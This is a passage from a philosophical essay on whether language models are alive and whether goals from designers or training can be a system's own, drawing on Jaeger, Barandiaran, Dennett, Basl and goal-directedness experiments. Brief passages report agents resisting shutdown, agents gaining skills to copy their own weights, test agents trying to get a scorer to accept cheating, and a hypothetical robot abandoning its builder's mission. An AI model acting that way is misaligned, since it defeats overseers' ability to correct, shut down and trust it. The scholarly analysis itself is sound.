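Haseltine's condition about energy corresponds to the weakest of Boden's three senses of metabolism, which a volcano also satisfies. A language model doesn't satisfy the strongest sense, because it doesn't use energy to build or repair itself. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, needs roughly 350 trillion arithmetic operations to read an essay of 1,750 tokens (words or parts of words) and write a summary of 250. A person who did one operation every 10 seconds, 40 hours a week, would take about 500 million years. Producing the summary doesn't change any of the model's weights.

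Training changes a language model's weights through a kind of negative feedback, but this corrects the model's output and doesn't maintain a body. Data centres keep their chips within a safe temperature range, which is homeostasis of a sort, but the cooling system would do the same whatever program the chips were running.

Some systems manage memory in a way that may be a closer parallel to homeostasis. A language model can take in only a limited length of text at a time, so on long tasks these systems have the model replace earlier text with a summary. This keeps an internal quantity, the length of the text, within a limit that depends on how the model is built, and the task may fail if the text gets too long. That failure would not harm the model's weights, whereas an animal that fails to regulate its temperature damages the tissues that do the regulating.

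### Who copies and who selects

The comparison with a virus is weaker than it looks. A viral genome contains instructions for making parts of new viruses, and the infected cell produces viruses by following them. An ordinary computer command copies a model's weights, as it would any other file. Engineers copy the weights, but the weights don't also serve as instructions for building the next machine, as the description does in von Neumann's scheme.

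Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from examples written by a large one, comes closer to reproduction. Barandiaran and Almendros report that the Chinese company DeepSeek generated about 800,000 chains of reasoning for this purpose. The smaller model inherits ways of reasoning but need not inherit any weights, and engineers still choose the examples and run the training. An AI agent that copied its own weights to another computer and ran them there would be a clearer case of reproduction. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that agents are acquiring some of the skills needed to do this.

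IAI's *Life doesn't have to be biological* describes a similar case in chemistry. RNA molecules can evolve in test tubes, but only if an experimenter keeps moving samples to new tubes, so most people are reluctant to call such a system alive. The NASA definition excludes it by requiring life to be self-sustained. Haseltine's definition has no such requirement, so language models can qualify more easily.

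Selection by people doesn't stop something from being alive, since breeders decide which dogs mate. But dogs produce their own puppies, whereas engineers produce the new versions of a language model. If something can be alive without making its own copies, Haseltine's definition also includes RNA in test tubes, at least if the molecules get energy from their surroundings. And if his four properties are enough, Tierra's programs were alive around 1990. They copied themselves, varied, competed, and ran on electricity, so they satisfy the definition better than language models do.

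### Preserving oneself or finishing a task

Uribe-Etxebarria's criteria avoid these difficulties because they don't involve copying or building. A language model easily meets the prediction criterion, since it is trained to predict the next token. Whether it acts with agency of its own is much harder to establish, and planning a task assigned by someone else isn't enough to show that it does.

His examples of self-preservation combine surviving in order to complete a task with surviving for its own sake. An agent that has to deliver a report might resist being switched off only because it could not deliver the report afterwards. For Jonas, by contrast, an organism's other aims serve the aim of staying alive. Researchers could distinguish the two by telling an agent that another system will finish its task after the shutdown. If the agent then stops resisting, it was resisting in order to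 get the task done.

They would also have to establish what the agent was preserving. Switching off an instance leaves the weights intact, so an agent that aimed to preserve its weights would often have no reason to resist. Uribe-Etxebarria's criteria already include agency and an aim, so meeting the criteria can't be an independent reason to think that a system has goals.

### Jaeger's three differences

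Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that no algorithm is an agent in the way even a bacterium is. He bases this on three differences between algorithms and organisms, which he calls autopoiesis, embodiment, and the contrast between a large and a small world.

Like Varela in his later work, Jaeger thinks autopoiesis gives an organism its basic goal, to keep making itself. Language models don't make themselves, and Jaeger argues that adding more weights will not turn them into agents, because agency depends on organisation rather than size. He accepts that programs can simulate self-production, for example when their operations rewrite the rules they follow. Self-production therefore separates organisms from current language models, but not obviously from every possible program.

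Jaeger thinks even a program of that kind would probably not be alive, because it would not be embodied as a cell is. Engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different machines. In a cell, software and hardware are inseparable, because the genome codes for the enzymes that read it, and those enzymes take their working shape only in the right chemical surroundings. Jaeger thinks installing an algorithm in a robot does not remove this difference.

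He is right about the contrast, and it explains why a broken chip does not damage a model's weights stored elsewhere. It is less clear why a goal should require software and hardware to be inseparable. If a person's mind could be copied into another body, as Uribe-Etxebarria imagines, it would be odd to conclude that the person had never wanted anything.

The remaining difference is in the problems that organisms and algorithms face. According to Jaeger, organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, and it may be hard to say what the problem is, while algorithms operate in a small world of explicit, well-defined data. He concludes that algorithms cannot use common sense or deal with ambiguity. The evidence since 2023 is against this conclusion. Barandiaran and Almendros report that language models have passed several tests of common sense, including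 some that researchers designed to be especially hard for them. Jaeger could call this mimicry, but he would then need other evidence that operating in a small world limits what an algorithm can do.

### The conditions for agency

Barandiaran and Almendros also deny that language models are agents, but they think dismissing what the models can do is a mistake. They apply the conditions of individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry, which Barandiaran helped formulate.

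A language model fails the individuality condition because it doesn't produce or maintain itself, and running it doesn't change it. It fails the normativity condition because nothing it does puts its existence at risk, and the measure of error used in training comes from outside the model. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model doesn't detect its mistakes unless prompted, although it often can when prompted. This is weaker evidence, because they also report that developers now build self-checking into many models. But even a model that checks its work unprompted fails the normativity condition, because its errors don't threaten its existence.

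Language models come closer to meeting the asymmetry condition. A prompt sets the model going, and Barandiaran and Almendros compare what follows to something rolling downhill. But each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model partly shapes the course of its own output. Adding memory, planning and tools gives it more control over what happens next.

They compare a model without these additions to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. He clearly has goals, so poor memory is not a decisive objection to attributing goals to a model. They think the important difference is that he has a living body and a web of habits built up over a lifetime. A model whose weights are fixed can't form lasting habits, because repeating an action doesn't strengthen the connections behind it.

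In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini similarly contrasts organisms, which use energy to maintain and reproduce themselves, with current AI systems, which pursue goals that people assign. Unlike Jaeger, he finds it plausible that digital systems will acquire a biological kind of agency, and he thinks this would not require high intelligence.

### Measuring how fully a model pursues a goal

Researchers can measure how a language model pursues a goal without first deciding whether it is alive. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how far a model uses the abilities it has toward a goal that someone gives it. A weak model can therefore be fully goal-directed and still fail. Their measure is

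GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score for acting at random, and R_c is what the model would score if it made full use of its abilities.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. With five blocks to choose from, two picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. In an invented example, a model can measure well enough to build towers averaging 17.3 cm, but the towers it builds average 16.4 cm. Its score is then (16.4 − 15)/(17.3 − 15), or about 0.6.

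To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues separately asked each model to measure the height of a single block. They recorded its errors and simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well in the larger task. In other tasks, the model had to plan two towers of nearly equal height, or plan and build them while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes interrupted it. In spring 2025, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using three to five blocks and running each task 30 times.

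Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

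The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable characteristic. Persistence alone would be a poor measure, since some weaker models got stuck taking measurements over and over, apparently because each repetition in the text made another more likely. This repetition resembles the single habit that Barandiaran and Rama compare to a parasite.

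Everitt and colleagues measured only goals stated in the prompt. They suggest that training may also have given the models background goals, such as keeping their answers short, which compete with the stated goal much as saving energy competes with an animal's other goals. The parallel is only partial, because an animal needs the energy it saves in order to live, while a model that takes fewer measurements saves nothing it needs.

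### Looking for a goal inside the model

Behaviour alone often can't show whether a system failed because it wasn't pursuing the goal or because it misunderstood its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues therefore also examined a model's internal states in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid with walls to a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time.

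The model did worse on larger grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. With the door removed, the key served no purpose, but the model still picked it up in 17% of trials, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The stated goal therefore explains most, but not all, of what the model did.

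They then trained a small separate network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and its best estimates of the positions of the model and the goal were less than two squares off on average. The model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid 82.5% of the time. Of its moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests many errors came from an inaccurate internal map. However, some of these matches would occur by chance, since there are only four possible moves and more than one can be optimal. The model's moves were also optimal slightly more often on the real grid, about 87% of the time.

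Arghal and colleagues found evidence that the model represents the endpoint, as Okasha's suggestion about goal-directed processes requires. They did not find evidence that this representation guides the model's moves. When they altered single layers of the network at the points where they had read the map, the model's behavior did not change.

### Whether this counts against the biological views

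These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that only a living thing can work flexibly toward a result. GPT-OSS-20B, which has no metabolism, homeostasis or offspring, took a detour to get a key when it needed one to reach the goal. This evidence also counts against Jaeger's view insofar as he claims that algorithms have different abilities from organisms.

Barandiaran and Almendros treat it as an open empirical question whether language models can behave as if they were agents. They hold that a system has a goal of its own only if its norms come from what it must do to maintain itself. A model can score highly on Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness and still have no goals of its own by this standard, so the two sides disagree mostly about what a goal is, not about what the models do.

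On the biological view, a model can pursue a result without having a goal in the biological sense. This protects the view from the evidence, but it also means that a model's lack of such goals is no reason to expect it to give up easily or to stay within its instructions. Investigators already explain the behaviour of AI agents by what the agents seem to be trying to achieve. For example, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises METR's August 2026 report on OpenAI's test agents as describing efforts to get a scoring program to accept cheating.

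The biological views would be easier to test if they predicted a difference in behaviour. One possible difference is in what a system does when nobody assigns it a task. An animal left alone eventually gets hungry and looks for food, whereas a language model without input does nothing. Engineers can keep a model active by repeatedly telling it to continue, and it may then settle on something to do. Its choice would probably depend on its training and the wording of the instruction, so researchers would still have to decide whether a goal from those sources could be the model's own.

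## Whether a goal given by designers or training can be a system's own

People who doubt that a language model could have goals of its own often point out that engineers decided what to train it for and users tell it what to do. On this view, a machine's goals derive from people, however flexibly it pursues them, while an organism's goals originate in the organism. Kant drew an early version of this contrast with his example of a watch, whose cause lies in a maker outside it.

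### The case for borrowed goals

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, rejects this view but illustrates it clearly. A device in an American drinks machine accepts quarters and rejects other objects. Such devices wrongly accept Panama's quarter-balboa coins from 1966 to 1984, because American mints struck them from the same stock as quarters. Suppose someone moves the machine to Panama to collect the local coins. The device responds to every coin as before, but accepting an American quarter used to be correct and is now a mistake. Only the owners' wishes have changed, so the standard for the device's success or failure must be theirs.

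Intentionality is the property of being about something or directed at something. John Searle and Jerry Fodor held that artefacts such as the coin checker have only derived intentionality, which comes from the purposes of the people who make and use them. They believed that people's own thoughts and goals have original intentionality.

Jaeger applies the contrast to every algorithm. He accepts that some programs choose between tasks without anyone intervening, but people still supply the instructions, the objectives, the data and the computing environment. He thinks machine learning only makes this harder to see. Engineers still set a language model the task of completing phrases, even though they don't write that goal into it line by line. A bacterium, by contrast, keeps itself alive without anyone having given it that task.

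Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, answers the objection that advanced systems set some goals for themselves by arguing that these are only sub-goals. A program that monitors people's mental health might learn to recognise a new warning sign and decide to recommend a helpline, but it does so to serve its designers' aim of getting people in distress to seek help. Popa makes the same argument about synthetic organisms that could reproduce. Scientists might give them this ability because it costs less than building each generation, and the offspring would then exist for the sake of the research. Popa accepts that some AI systems are agents in a minimal sense, but says their goals belong to the people who design and approve them.

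Popa's main concern is responsibility. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a learning machine goes wrong, there may be nobody to hold responsible, because its behaviour came from what it learned and not from any instruction. If a rover on Mars taught itself new ways to explore and fell into a hole, its engineers could not have foreseen the fall. Popa answers that the engineers gave the rover the goal of exploring, so it is their job to make it explore well. This is persuasive about responsibility, but it doesn't settle whose goal it is. A farmer may be responsible when his dog chases the neighbour's sheep, even though the dog is the one that wants to chase them.

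### A robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett replies with a thought experiment. Someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for over 400 years, and the sleeper can't rely on distant descendants to provide them. A fixed installation couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway through it, so the sleeper builds a giant robot to carry the capsule around.

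The robot has to find energy and avoid danger with nobody awake to guide it. It may meet robots guarding other sleepers, so it must also be able to judge when to compete and when to form an alliance. It will work out new goals as conditions change, and some of these may occupy it for a century. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission for an aim that its builder never had and would have hated.

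The argument continues in three steps.

1. If artefacts can have only borrowed goals, the robot's goals are all borrowed, however well it plans and learns.
2. People stand to their genes much as the robot stands to the sleeper. Natural selection produced human bodies and brains because they helped genes to spread, although people have since come to want things that do nothing for their genes.
3. People's goals are therefore borrowed too, and being borrowed can't be what prevents a machine from really having goals.

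Searle and Fodor reject the argument's first step, because they think the robot only behaves as if it were planning and deciding. But they then need another difference between the robot and a person, since both are products of something else. Fred Dretske, who thought learning could turn behaviour into action, told Dennett that the robot could acquire goals of its own by learning, but could not have any when its builder first switched it on. Dennett objects that natural selection is also a process of trial and error, so if learning can give an inner state a purpose, selection should be able to as well. This is a good reason to extend Dretske's view to unlearned behaviour, such as a newly hatched cuckoo pushing other eggs out of the nest, but not to deny goals to the robot, which has centuries in which to learn.

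The comparison with genes is easier to attack, because a goal has to be borrowed from someone who has it, and genes, unlike the sleeper, don't want anything. Dennett admits that selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but replies that it still favours designs for particular reasons, as it favoured hearts for pumping and not for their rhythm. This explains how a heart can have a function without a designer, but it doesn't identify anyone from whom people could have borrowed their goals. The critics therefore seem right that human goals are original in one sense, since nobody had them before organisms did. However, some of the robot's later goals could be original in the same sense, because its builder never had them and perhaps nobody else did.

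Dennett (1994) wrote in *Postscript, 1994* that he was surprised philosophers had dismissed the comparison as too radical, since he thought the biology behind it was uncontroversial. Nanay (2006) disputes this in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* Suppose a woman inherits a useful mutation that first appeared in her parent, and her uncle, who lacked it, died young. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that mutation and inheritance explain why she has the trait, and that her uncle's death is irrelevant. Karen Neander answered that selection does help to explain traits when changes accumulate over many generations. Dennett's comparison depends on Neander being right.

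Nanay also argues that the comparison would fail even if selection were part of the explanation. His shirt is white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it that morning, but its colour isn't derived from that event. He thinks a goal or function is derived only if the design is enough to explain it. Designing a corkscrew to open bottles is enough to give that corkscrew its function. But selection acted on the hearts of a person's ancestors, and it explains the function of that person's heart only if all these hearts are of one type. Nanay finds no satisfactory way to define the type. Defining it by function would be circular. Defining it by shape fails because hearts vary between species and some are malformed, and defining it by shared descent would put an eagle's wing in the same type as an ancient amphibian's foreleg.

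A defender of selected effects could do without types and ask only what selection recently favoured in the ancestors of this particular heart. But the contrast has a more serious weakness for goals. The builder's plan may be enough to explain what the survival robot is for, but not what the robot is trying to do once it has taken up another cause. The coin checker makes function and goal easy to confuse, because it isn't trying to do anything. Nanay says his argument doesn't show that computers can't think.

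Nahas argues that agents must come before artefacts, because we can't explain what an artefact is for without mentioning an agent who made or uses it. He is right that the first agents cannot have been artefacts, but it doesn't follow that an artefact could never become an agent.

### Goals that are written in, trained or open to revision

The survival robot differs from the coin checker in several ways at once. Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, separates such differences by treating autonomy as a matter of degree along three dimensions. A system is more autonomous if its responses depend on its past experience as well as its present surroundings. It is also more autonomous if it generated the mechanisms that control its behaviour instead of having them imposed on it, or if it can reflect on those mechanisms and change them.

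A goal that someone writes in by hand scores low on all three. A thermostat's set point doesn't depend on the thermostat's history, someone else chose it, and the thermostat can't reconsider it.

Training is less straightforward because it can affect a system's means, its ends, or both. Boden describes simulated robots whose control networks evolved to suit a task. When a robot with eyes and whiskers didn't need the whiskers, its network could lose its links to them and use the spare units for vision. The researchers hadn't planned this change, so the system developed its own means, but to an end they had set by choosing the task. Popa sees AI systems in general this way.

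Training can also produce goals that nobody chose. The language model that kept fetching a key after researchers had removed the locked door was doing something that its instructions did not require and its designers presumably did not intend. This may have been only a habit, but if such a tendency became flexible and persistent enough to count as a goal, it would be hard to say whose goal the model had adopted.

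Jaeger could answer that the task of completing phrases still came from outside the system. But what a process selects for can differ from what the resulting system pursues, as with the plankton that track light. Similarly, engineers may choose a training task without choosing every goal that training produces.

Moosavi (2023), in *Will intelligent machines become moral patients?*, notes that machines' ability to learn makes them independent in an important sense, because people don't directly determine everything the machines do. A goal acquired this way could be the machine's own even though the machine didn't choose it, just as a person's hunger is their own even though they didn't choose to be hungry.

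The ability to revise goals also matters, because if a system can examine a goal from its designers and either keep or reject it, the designers' choice no longer fully explains why it has the goal. Even a desire that arises in a person's own body can seem, in some sense, not fully his own if he rejects it. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the example of an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. But a system that revises a goal still relies on things it already cares about, and these may have come from the same source. For example, a woman who questions her parents' religion may do so because they also brought her up to care about the truth.

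Popa would probably treat a revised goal as another sub-goal. An experiment could test whether it is. Suppose the survival robot forms an alliance to protect the sleeper, and the alliance later begins to endanger the capsule. If the robot leaves when it discovers this, the alliance was only a means. If it stays and finds new ways to keep the alliance going when something threatens it, the alliance has become an end in itself. Researchers could similarly arrange for an AI system's sub-goal to stop serving its assigned task, and see whether the system still pursues it. They would have to check that the system adapts how it pursues the sub-goal, since a habit would also persist. According to Popa, a 2019 review by Ezenkwu and Starkey found that most approaches did not produce systems that identified their own goals, but the review predates current AI agents.

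### The parity argument

Some environmental ethicists believe that a maple tree has a good of its own although it feels nothing. On this view, acid is bad for the tree because the tree's parts work towards its survival and reproduction. Basl (2014), in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, calls interests of this kind "teleo interests", to distinguish them from psychological interests, which require attitudes such as liking and disliking. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, quotes Basl's 2019 definition, under which an organism has something as an end if and only if selection at the level of individual organisms favoured it in the organism's ancestors. Under the same definition, whatever promotes one of those ends is good for the organism.

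Basl argues that anyone who accepts this about trees should accept it about machines. A computer's parts have purposes too, and those purposes are less open to doubt because people assigned them deliberately. The usual reply is that a machine's ends derive from ours. Basl distinguishes two things this could mean and thinks neither excludes machines.

The claim that a machine's goals are not its own could mean that machines exist only because people want to use them. The same is true of maize, yet a drought is bad for a field of maize even if the farmer has abandoned it. The claim could also mean that we have to mention a designer's intentions to explain why a machine has the ends it has. But we might also have to mention a mother's intentions to explain why her son wants to be a lawyer, and a promotion would still be good for him. Human intentions have also influenced the evolution of many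 plants and animals. In 2013 Basl and Ronald Sandler also used the case of synthetic organisms, which biologists design much as engineers design artefacts.

These examples show that a thing's ends can depend on other people and still be its own, but they don't show that machines have such ends. The son has preferences, and the maize grows and repairs itself, so each has some feature, apart from its origin, that could make its good its own. A critic can say that machines have no such feature. But anyone who grounds the good of a tree in selection alone can't give this reply. On their view, growth and repair matter only because selection favoured them, and it is hard to see why selection by engineers should count for less.

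Readers can respond to the parity argument by attributing a good to both trees and machines or by denying it to both, and the argument doesn't favour either response. Basl attributes a good to both, but argues that the interests of current machines make no practical difference to how we should treat them. Joel Feinberg and others deny it to both. They think it absurd that a kitchen knife could have interests, and conclude that having parts with functions can't be enough to give a tree interests either.

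### A defence of the difference

Moosavi thinks both responses are premature, although she agrees that earlier attempts to separate organisms from artefacts have failed. Gary Varner, for instance, held that only natural selection gives a thing interests. Moosavi objects that he doesn't explain why natural selection should matter more than artificial selection. His view also implies that synthetic organisms have no interests and that clay crystals may have them, since a population of these crystals can meet the conditions for natural selection.

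Moosavi traces the problem to reductionist accounts of function, which restate what a part is for in purely causal terms. The selected-effects theory does this when it says that roots have the function of absorbing water because ancestral roots were retained for doing so. She believes that her criticism applies to the organisational account too. She defends a version of the argument based on a non-reductionist account, which holds that biological functions can't be fully restated in purely causal terms. She argues that, on this version, organisms have a good of their own but machines don't. She points out that when people say washing a knife by hand is good for it, they usually mean only that it helps the knife work well.

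Moosavi acknowledges that this version of the argument is more limited in ambition and reach. Any non-reductionist account will fail to persuade someone who doubts that trees have purposes, because it doesn't derive those purposes from anything the doubter already accepts. It would also need a way to classify a machine that built and repaired its own parts. If such a machine counted as an organism, the important distinction would not be whether people made a thing.

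### What "own" could mean

There are at least four things that someone might require before calling a goal a system's own, and they give different results.

| Requirement | Coin checker | Survival robot | Bacterium | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else had the goal first | No | Not for guarding the sleeper, but perhaps for later goals | Yes | For some goals |
| The system would go on pursuing it if its maker's wishes changed | No, since it pursues nothing | Yes | Yes, since it has no maker | Yes |
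| Failure damages the system | No | Only if it runs out of energy or gets hurt | Yes | For some goals |
| The system can revise the goal | No | Yes | No | Often |

Investigators could test whether a system meets each requirement. Records of design and training would help show whether anyone had the goal before the system did. To learn whether the goal depends on the designers' current wishes, investigators could change what the designers want, without telling or altering the system, and see whether it keeps overcoming obstacles to the old goal. They could also let the system fail at the goal and check whether this damages it, or give it reasons to drop the goal and see how it responds.

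Even with all these results, no further experiment would show which requirement is right. Choosing one is partly a decision about how to use the word "own", and a sensible choice depends on why we are asking. Someone who wants to know whether a system will stop when its designers change their minds needs the second requirement. The third is more relevant to whether failure is bad for the system, and the fourth to whether we could hold the system responsible.

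Any criterion for when a goal is a system's own must apply equally to organisms and machines. If a goal is a system's own only when nobody gave it that goal, many of the goals that people learn from their parents are not their own. If the system must be able to revise the goal, bacteria have no goals of their own. Jaeger objects both that an algorithm's goals come from outside and that algorithms don't make themselves, but one objection can apply without the other. A bacterium with a designed genome makes itself even though people planned it, while training could give a program a goal that nobody intended. Jaeger bases an organism's goals on its making itself, so he should say that the bacterium's goals are its own and the program's are not. His argument would then no longer depend on who gave a system its goals.
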